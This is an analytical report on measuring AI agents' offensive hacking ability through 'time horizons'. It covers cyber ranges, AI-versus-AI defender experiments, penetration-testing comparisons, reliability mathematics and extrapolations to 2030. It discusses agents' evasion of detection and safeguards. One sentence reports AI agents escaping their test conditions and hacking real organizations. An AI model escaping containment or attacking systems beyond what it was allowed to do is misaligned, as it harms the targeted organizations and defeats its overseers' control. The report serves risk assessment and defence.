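Developers can also widen the gap deliberately. Training a model on many security exercises could raise its hacking horizon without improving its other work as much, and removing such material could do the opposite. Mythos Preview's larger lead on cyber tests would fit either extra security training or a general improvement that happened to be especially useful for hacking.

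Safeguards could also make the two trends diverge, because refusals affect hacking tests far more than ordinary software tests. AISI can test models with their safeguards disabled, but most outside researchers can't, so they could find that hacking horizons stay flat or fall while software horizons keep rising.

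## What does a cyber time horizon say about real attacks?

A cyber time horizon probably overstates what an agent could do against an organization with an alert security team, and may understate the danger to an organization without one. AISI warns that its trend doesn't show how models' abilities "will translate against defended, real-world systems".

### What do the tests leave out?

In most hacking tests, nobody responds to the attack. An agent can try one idea after another until its tokens run out, while in a real company someone might notice after a few attempts and disconnect the machine. Leaving out defenders makes time horizons too high an estimate of what agents can do in real operations.

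Most tests also have no penalty for being noticed, so agents have no reason to work quietly. In February 2025, the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* listed poor coverage of defensive monitoring as a weakness of CTF challenges. This omission again makes horizons too high, especially as a guide to espionage, where attackers need to stay hidden for months. It matters less for ransomware, where attackers only have to avoid notice until they have locked the files.

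Unclear goals in real attacks can make horizons either too high or too low. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the agents had to recover one specific password record. A spy who wants a company's research plans must work out where they are and whether the files are the right ones, so horizons are too high for this kind of attack. They can be too low for theft, because a thief can be satisfied with other valuable data. An agent that misses its assigned target but finds the payroll database fails the test, even though the database would be valuable to a criminal. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, including their freedom to choose goals, and nine arguments for defenders.

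The tests also leave out most reconnaissance. A CTF challenge always has a solution, and AISI's ranges start once the attacker has access to the network. Real attackers must study an organization and look for a way in, often following leads that go nowhere. Horizons are therefore too high as estimates of what a model could do against one chosen organization. The error is smaller for criminals who scan thousands of organizations and attack the weakest.

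The tests also leave out long waits. An attacker might wait days for an employee to log in, but human expert time includes only the work, so ten hours of work spread over a month would still be a ten-hour task. Waiting itself uses almost no tokens, but the network may change in the meantime and the agent must pick up where it left off, so horizons are probably somewhat too high for such operations. There is little evidence on how much this matters.

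### What happens when a defender responds?

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares the same attacks with and without AI defenders, and is the source of Alias Robotics' claim that defenders cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. With no defender and an hour per network, Claude Opus 4.6 captured all 6 flags on a 6-machine network and 20 of 30 on a 30-machine network. It captured none when a second copy of Opus 4.6 defended the network and controlled every machine. The defence cost less than $3 per network.

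However, the defender of the larger network won by blocking connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. A real company couldn't do this for long, because its staff and customers need the servers. When Opus 4.6 defended only one machine, the attacker still captured 4 of the 6 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of the 30 on the large one. These rates are all above 55%, so they fall outside the headline range.

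Two further exercises came from a company that trains military and government teams. The first used a simulated corporate network. Without a defender, the attacker compromised 11 machines in 4 hours and 11 minutes. With a defender, it compromised only 6 and needed 12 hours and 9 minutes, but it still gained control of the whole domain. The defender had a 30-minute head start, full documentation and the administrators' passwords. The times given are running times, whereas horizons are measured in human expert time, so the results don't mean that a defender cuts a model's horizon to a third.

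In the second exercise, the attacker took over every machine when the network had no defender, but none when a defender was present. The undefended attack took about 48 hours over several sessions, however, while the researchers stopped both defended runs within seven hours because the attacker had stalled. In one of those runs, a smaller defending model put its protections on the wrong machine, but the attack still failed, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. The experiments show that defenders can slow or stop an AI attacker, but there have been too few experiments, and they vary too much, to estimate how much to discount a horizon.

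### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) compared ten security professionals with seven AI agents on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers asked each professional to work for at least ten hours. Six of the agents already existed, and the researchers built the seventh, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs others that work in parallel. Each vulnerability earned points for its seriousness and technical difficulty.

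One version of ARTEMIS came second, with 95.2 points to the best professional's 111.4. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, and it cost $59 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. Another version, which used only GPT-5, cost $18 an hour and beat half the professionals, although just 55% of its findings were valid.

The study also shows that CTF scores can be poor predictors of performance on a real network. On *Cybench*, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a standard scaffold called CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to chance. On the university's network, the same model scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent, the lowest score of any participant that found anything. A horizon based on CTF challenges and a simple scaffold could therefore badly understate what a model with a better scaffold can do on a real network.

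ARTEMIS had more trouble finding weaknesses than exploiting them. When researchers gave it hints of varying detail about four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed, it found each one at least once, but rarely when the hints were vague. In a CTF challenge, the agent starts with a system that it knows has a flaw, so part of the search is already done. This supports the view that leaving out reconnaissance makes horizons too high.

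The test was easier than a real attack in one important way, because the university's IT staff knew about it and let through suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. It was also shorter than a normal professional assessment, which takes one to two weeks, and had too few participants for strong statistical conclusions. All the models date from 2025, so the ranking is out of date.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a more recent test on a copy of AISI's research platform. The copy had the same detection systems as the live version but no real users or data. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

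A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it. This result comes from only one platform, but it suggests that the lack of a penalty for detection matters less when the target has only basic monitoring.

### What changes when novices use agents?

RAND, a US research organization, studied who can carry out an attack. In an earlier experiment, it gave people eight hours to solve CTF challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Even participants with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder challenges, and the AI's help made no statistically significant difference.

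In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process froze.

These results can't give a time horizon because the people in the earlier study weren't experts. RAND also changed both the models and the way people used them, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more. In addition, one agent saved time by building on what another had left behind on a target. But the study does show something about how much skill an operator needs, which a horizon doesn't measure. If two agents had the same one-hour horizon, but one needed a skilled operator and the other worked for anyone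 who could install it, the second would be far more dangerous.

### Why can a model pass single tasks but fail a whole attack?

GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours in Lyptus's study but completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. It often found a plausible way in, then lost track of the attack between stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular warned that its results were "not real-world attack effectiveness".

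By September 2026, Irregular was getting very different results from GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks, single tasks | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation, single tasks | 72% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion, single tasks | 53% | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 0% | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. Irregular may have changed its setup between February and September, so the comparison with GPT-5.3 Codex is rough. Even so, the models are now largely able to finish long attacks, while their evasion scores have hardly changed. A horizon measured without defenders would rise as models got better at finishing attacks, but it would not show the lack of progress in evasion.

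Small gains on each stage could account for the rise from 27% to 59%. If a scenario had ten independent stages, a model would need to complete about 88% of stages to reach the first figure and about 95% to reach the second. (Irregular doesn't say how many stages its scenarios have.)

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target.

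OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra developed working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in expert-led tests. The two organizations may use "hardened" differently, and the experts may have given the model more help. Either way, GPT-6 Astra can attack some real software whose flaws nobody planted, which is stronger evidence about real attacks than a CTF score.

### How reliable does an attacker need to be?

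The arguments Lohn collects include both that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defence. These two seem to contradict each other, but which one applies depends on the attacker.

A criminal gang that can cheaply attack many companies doesn't need a reliable agent. If the agent has a chance p of succeeding against each of n independent targets, its chance of at least one success is

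1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 20% chance per target, ten targets give about an 89% chance of at least one success.

An 80% horizon greatly understates what such a gang could do. On a success curve with a slope of 0.6, an agent's 20% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 20% of the time, is about 25 times its 80% horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would correspond to a 20% horizon of about six and a half hours.

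But the gang does need different targets. Suppose the agent's success rate is 20% because it always gets into one network in five and never into the others. Ten attempts on the same network would still have a 20% chance of success, while attempts on ten networks chosen at random would have an 89% chance of at least one success. Targets can also warn each other. If a security company recognized the attack after three failures and protected the other seven targets, the gang's chance of getting into at least one network would fall to 49%.

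An attacker who wants one particular organization may have to complete a long chain of steps. If each of n steps has a chance p of success and all must succeed, the chance of completing the attack is

p^n

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack. An agent that completes 98% of steps would finish an attack of that length about 52% of the time.

This assumes that one failed step ends the attack. When nobody is watching, the agent can usually try again. If it could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it would finish about 99% of the time.

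A defender who notices failed steps can stop the attacker from retrying them, and may notice successful steps too. If each step also had a 2% chance of getting the attacker caught, the chance of finishing without retries would fall from 52% to 27%.

For an intelligence agency, even an 80% success rate may therefore be too low. One failure could expose the operation and prompt the target to fix the flaw. An operation of five tasks, each as long as the agent's 80% horizon, would succeed only 33% of the time if no task could be retried.

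Testers can run an AI agent repeatedly and report both its average result for a single run and a cumulative count of what it finds. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which proposes a method for testing agents on authorized attacks, recommends repeated runs and a cumulative count. The count is more relevant to a gang that can keep trying, while the average is more relevant to an attacker with only one chance.

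### Do horizons overstate or understate the danger?

The main argument that time horizons overstate the danger is that real attackers face obstacles the tests leave out. In a statement quoted by Mathur, AISI points out that a real attacker would have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace a security team. AI companies also monitor how people use their best models and block some requests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the deputy chief technology officer of the NCSC, says that even the Zero Energy results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

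Some people think horizons understate the danger because testers limit what the models can do. AISI, for example, used a simple scaffold and a token cap, which shortened its estimate of the best 80% horizon by a factor of seven.

A human helper could matter just as much, but Help Net Security notes that AISI didn't measure this on Zero Energy. In the 32-step example, a person who could rescue the agent from a single failed step would raise its chance of finishing from 52% to 87%. The helper would only have to solve the one problem that stopped the agent, so the attack wouldn't need an expert supervising it throughout.

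Real networks can also be easier to attack than test networks. Zero Energy, a small test network, lacks the old, neglected systems that many companies have. Haigh thinks it may be more secure than many live networks, and that the newest models could perhaps already break into some UK companies' networks without human help. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use, but such tests can understate the danger as well as overstate it.

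UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test conditions that year and hacked real organizations, so the capability extends beyond tests.

The case that time horizons understate the danger is stronger for organizations with little monitoring. Many of the obstacles that the tests leave out are also absent at these organizations, and a real attacker can use a larger budget, a better scaffold and some human help. There is much less evidence about closely monitored organizations. GPT-6 Astra's evasion score of 52% suggests that detection is still a serious obstacle, but nobody has measured how much a capable security team would shorten the model's horizon.

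## What does extrapolating the trend imply?

If the published trends continue, then between mid-2027 and early 2029 the best models will reach a 50% chance of completing a hacking task that takes an expert a 40-hour working week. For a task that takes a working month, the range is spring 2028 to autumn 2030. These dates apply to tests in which no defender responds, and they start from horizons measured with small token budgets. Most of the earlier extrapolations that we can check underestimated how fast horizons would grow.

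### Working out the dates

A horizon that starts at h₀ and doubles every d months will, after t months, be

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

The time it takes to reach a longer horizon, H, is therefore

t = d · log₂(H/h₀)

where the logarithm is the number of doublings needed. In February 2026 the best 50% horizon on Lyptus Research's tasks was 3.2 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. A 40-hour week is 12.5 times as long, or 3.64 doublings. At Lyptus's rate since 2024, 5.7 months per doubling, that takes 21 months.

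The table applies the formula to the task lengths in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents that extends METR's software trend in the same way.

| Human expert time | Doublings from 3.2 hours | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 5.7 months | Doubling every 9.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 1.32 | 6 months (August 2026) | 8 months (October 2026) | 13 months (March 2027) |
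| Working week (40 hours) | 3.64 | 17 months (July 2027) | 21 months (November 2027) | 36 months (February 2029) |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.71 | 27 months (May 2028) | 33 months (November 2028) | 56 months (October 2030) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.29 | 44 months (October 2029) | 53 months (July 2030) | 91 months (September 2033) |

The 4.7-month column is only illustrative, because AISI fitted that rate to 80% horizons on different tasks. A projection using only AISI's numbers would start from its July 2026 estimates of the best 80% horizon, which were 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach 40 hours in March 2028 with the smaller token budget and February 2027 with the larger. AISI doesn't give these dates, and it describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

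Models reach any given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%. On a success curve with a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings behind the 50% horizon, which is 13 months at 5.7 months per doubling. If AISI's estimate of their lag still holds, open-weight models would reach each length four to seven months after closed models.

Lyptus's rate and starting point are both uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a doubling time of 131 days for METR's software trend since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. If Lyptus's 5.7 months is uncertain by the same proportion, a working-week horizon is 17 to 26 months away. An error of a factor of two in the 3.2-hour starting point, which is typical for a single horizon, would move every date in the 5.7-month column by another 5.7 months.

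### Does the starting level matter more than the rate?

The starting point matters for short extrapolations. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. From there, at 5.7 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working week in only 11 months, which moves the date from November 2027 to January 2027. The higher start brings every date forward by about 10 months because it skips 1.7 doublings.

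A longer doubling time delays the predicted dates for longer tasks more. Using Lyptus's doubling time of 9.8 months instead of its 5.7 adds 4.1 months per doubling, which delays the predicted date by 5 months for tasks that take a working day, 15 for a week, 23 for a month and 38 for a year. For any task longer than about 17 hours, the choice between those two doubling times changes the date more than the choice between the two starting levels.

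The gap between 4.7 and 5.7 months is much less important. It adds only one month per doubling, so the starting level matters more even for a task that takes a working year. Anyone trying to date the 40-hour horizon would therefore learn more from a careful test of how token budgets affect today's models than from settling which of those two rates is right. (The 10.5 hours is itself doubtful. Some of the gain came from second attempts, and the longest tasks listed in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* take 6.8 hours.)

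### How well did earlier extrapolations do?

In July 2025 Peters wrote that the six-minute horizon he had measured "could reach a full week in a little over five years". But his doubling time of five months implies 3.6 years for a 40-hour week, or 4.5 years for a 168-hour week.

At the same doubling time, six minutes becomes 24 minutes after ten months. Lyptus reported over three hours at about that point, in April 2026, or eight times as long. Most of the gap came from the change of method, since Lyptus's trend line puts the best models of mid-2025 at around an hour. The best horizon then grew roughly threefold in the eight months to February 2026, as Peters's rate predicts. He therefore seems to have had the growth rate about right, despite starting from a horizon that was far too low.

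This comparison relies on a fitted line. A better one would use the two studies' results for each older model that both tested. Other researchers could do this, since Lyptus has published its data.

METR's software trend is a cleaner test because METR has scored old and new models on the same tasks. In March 2025, it estimated a doubling time of about seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, had a horizon of about an hour, so extrapolating the trend gave a little over three hours for February 2026. METR measured just under 12 hours for Opus 4.6, nearly four times the prediction.

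AISI's hacking trends, with doubling times of 8 months and 4.7 months, stopped matching new results sooner. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends in April 2026, five months after AISI made the first estimate and two months after the second.

All these misses were in the same direction, but they aren't independent, because they cover overlapping months and many of the same models. A single burst of progress could have caused most of them. At least one miss was in the opposite direction. Naam found that progress on OpenAI's internal research tasks fell short of METR's trend.

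The projections from February 2026 will be harder to check. They put the 50% horizon in December 2026 at 14 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months, 11 hours if every 5.7 months, and 6.5 hours if every 9.8 months. AISI's narrow suite has so few long tasks that its results can barely distinguish these predictions. *The Customer Is the Builder* checks METR's trend by fitting the line only to older models and comparing it with later results, but notes that such a check can't validate the future path.

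### Why might growth stay exponential?

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets out a simple mechanism. Suppose a task has n independent steps and the model fails each one with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate q and solving for n gives the longest task it can do at that rate:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

Halving a model's error rate per step doubles its horizon. At a 50% success rate, a model that fails 1% of steps can manage a task of 69 steps, and one that fails 0.5% can manage 138.

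Errors typically follow a power law, falling as the computing power used in training grows. If ε is proportional to C^(−α), where C is computing power, the horizon grows in proportion to C^α. So if computing power grows exponentially, doubling every m months, the horizon also grows exponentially, doubling every m/α months. The paper cites work that found such a power law between training compute and horizon length, although some of the horizons came from benchmark scores rather than timed tasks.

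Like Ord's half-life model, the mechanism assumes a constant risk of failure, which Hamilton's results make doubtful.

Past data also fit an exponential reasonably well. For models answering without written reasoning, *Think Fast* finds that an exponential curve explains 87% of the variation in horizons, compared with 82% for a hyperbolic curve and 46% for a straight line. This is good evidence against linear growth, but the gap between the exponential and hyperbolic fits is too small to rule out faster-than-exponential growth. Small changes in the data also greatly shifted the date on which the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity.

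### Why might growth speed up?

AI systems could speed up the trend by helping to build their successors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a central value of 0.46 (range 0.31 to 0.71) for the share of horizon growth that comes from better software. If the rest comes from computing power and AI doubles only the speed of software progress, horizons would grow 1.46 times as fast, and a 5.7-month doubling time would shorten to 3.9 months. Starting from 3.2 hours, horizons would reach a working week in 14 months instead of 21.

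The most direct evidence that this has begun is METR's assessment that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. If hacking horizons had, from February onwards, doubled twice as fast as in Lyptus's trend, they would reach 40 hours in December 2026. No one could confirm that figure with AISI's narrow suite, and Anthropic's redactions make METR's assessment hard to check.

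Gains in reliability could compound too. When a model completes 99% of steps, raising that by half a percentage point doubles its horizon, and another quarter of a point doubles it again. If developers could keep cutting the error rate by the same number of percentage points each year, horizons would grow faster than exponentially. Under the power law, growth would be slower, because each halving of the error rate takes the same multiple of computing power as the one before.

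If Hamilton's curve with k at 0.6 is right, halving the risk of failure throughout a task would multiply the horizon by 3.2 instead of 2. Growth would then be faster but still exponential, unless newer models also have lower values of k.

### Why might growth slow down?

Growth in horizons may depend on continued growth in computing power, which is expensive. If software supplies 46% of horizon growth, halting growth in computing power would lengthen a 5.7-month doubling time to about 12 months. Halving the growth in computing power would lengthen it to about 8 months, and horizons would reach a working week in 28 months. Having less computing power for experiments might also slow software progress, which would make all these times longer.

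The cost of running a model is less likely to be the constraint. AISI's best 80% horizon was seven times as long with 20 times the tokens. If that relationship continued, the same model would need about 250 million tokens per attempt to go from a 14-hour horizon to a 40-hour one. At the price AISI paid for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on its Zero Energy range, those tokens would cost about $580, while a human expert at $100 an hour would cost $4,000 for 40 hours.

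A shortage of long training tasks could be a bigger problem. Models improve at hacking partly by practising on tasks that a computer can score, and realistic long ones are hard to make. AISI needed five months to build and secure Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on it took 15.4 hours, so a developer training on a similar range would wait about that long to learn whether an attempt had succeeded. This evidence is indirect because AISI was building a test, not training material. Developers can also run many attempts at once, and skills that a model learns on shorter tasks may carry over to longer ones.

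Companies may also hold back their strongest models or block hacking requests. This would flatten a trend measured on public models without slowing the underlying technology. It affects AISI's trend less because AISI tests some models before release and can have their safeguards disabled. AISI warns that access to "today's controlled capabilities may diffuse over time", so limits on release may only delay their spread.

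Small changes of pace have little effect on the nearer dates and a large effect on the distant ones. Suppose the first doubling takes 5.7 months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is

t = 5.7 · (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

| 50% horizon | Each doubling 10% quicker | Steady | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week | 18 months | 21 months | 24 months |
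| Working month | 26 months | 33 months | 41 months |
| Working year | 36 months | 53 months | 81 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the formula reaches an infinite horizon after 57 months, so that pattern can't continue indefinitely. The projected date for a horizon of one working week is still useful for planning, because it changes by only about three months either way. The date for a horizon of one working year depends almost entirely on which curve you choose.

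### What is a one-month hacking task?

In these projections, a month of work means a single connected task that would take one expert 167 hours. Most attacks of that size involve more than one person. A month's work for a team of five is about 835 expert hours. If the time horizon doubles every 5.7 months, models would reach that level 13 months after they reach a month's work for one person. The claim that AI can do "a month of hacking" is therefore ambiguous without the number of experts.

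A team also divides its work. Suppose five people finish a campaign of twenty separate eight-hour jobs in less than a week. The campaign takes 160 hours of work, about a month for one person, but no single job requires a model with a horizon longer than a day, as long as someone or something coordinates the results. Groups of agents might manage campaigns like this years before any single model has a one-month horizon.

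Intrusions do last for weeks, but their duration doesn't measure how much work they take. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites data from the security company Mandiant showing that in 2025 attackers spent a median of 14 days inside a network before being detected. Some of that time was spent waiting, and the figure excludes preparation before the break-in. The paper argues that patient attackers can learn about their target and recover from failed attempts. Without this kind of learning, a month-long test would be only a series of shorter tasks.

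An agent might also finish such a task well within those 14 days. If it worked five times as fast as a person, 167 hours of expert work would take it about a day and a half.

Researchers would struggle to establish human times for tasks this long. Even for tasks of eight hours or more, METR relied mostly on estimates. Timing three experts on one 167-hour task would cost about $50,000 at $100 an hour, and twenty such tasks would cost about $1 million. A government could afford that, and the UK recently announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Finding enough experts willing to spend a month on a test may be harder, and some of them would fail the task. Until someone times experts on such tasks, a "one-month horizon" will rest mainly on experts' guesses about how long the work takes.

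### What do official bodies expect?

The UK's NCSC makes dated predictions about events rather than task lengths. In its annual review of 3 November 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware by 2028. Constantin (2026) reported in *NCSC annual review* that it also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will by then "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals". Its chief executive, Richard Horne, named China as the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

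These predictions are more specific than those the NCSC made in May 2025 for the period to 2027. The NCSC wrote that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking operations more effective and efficient, and it expected a growing divide between organizations that could keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that couldn't.

It isn't clear whether time horizons influenced either set of predictions. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), the assessment that looks ahead to 2028, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. Those sources could include AISI's trends. AISI says it works with the NCSC and tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, but it also says its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

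Other agencies are vaguer about dates. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, NCSC New Zealand expects attackers to exploit newly found flaws faster and at greater scale. In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urge organizations to act quickly.

The NCSC's warnings would make sense even if horizons stopped growing. Most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 relied on familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC saw no AI use in real attacks that enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects attackers in 2028 to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. An attacker can do this with many short tasks.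 The three rates in the first table put the 50% horizon between 16 and 95 hours at the start of 2028, but an organization that leaves known flaws unpatched is exposed at either figure.
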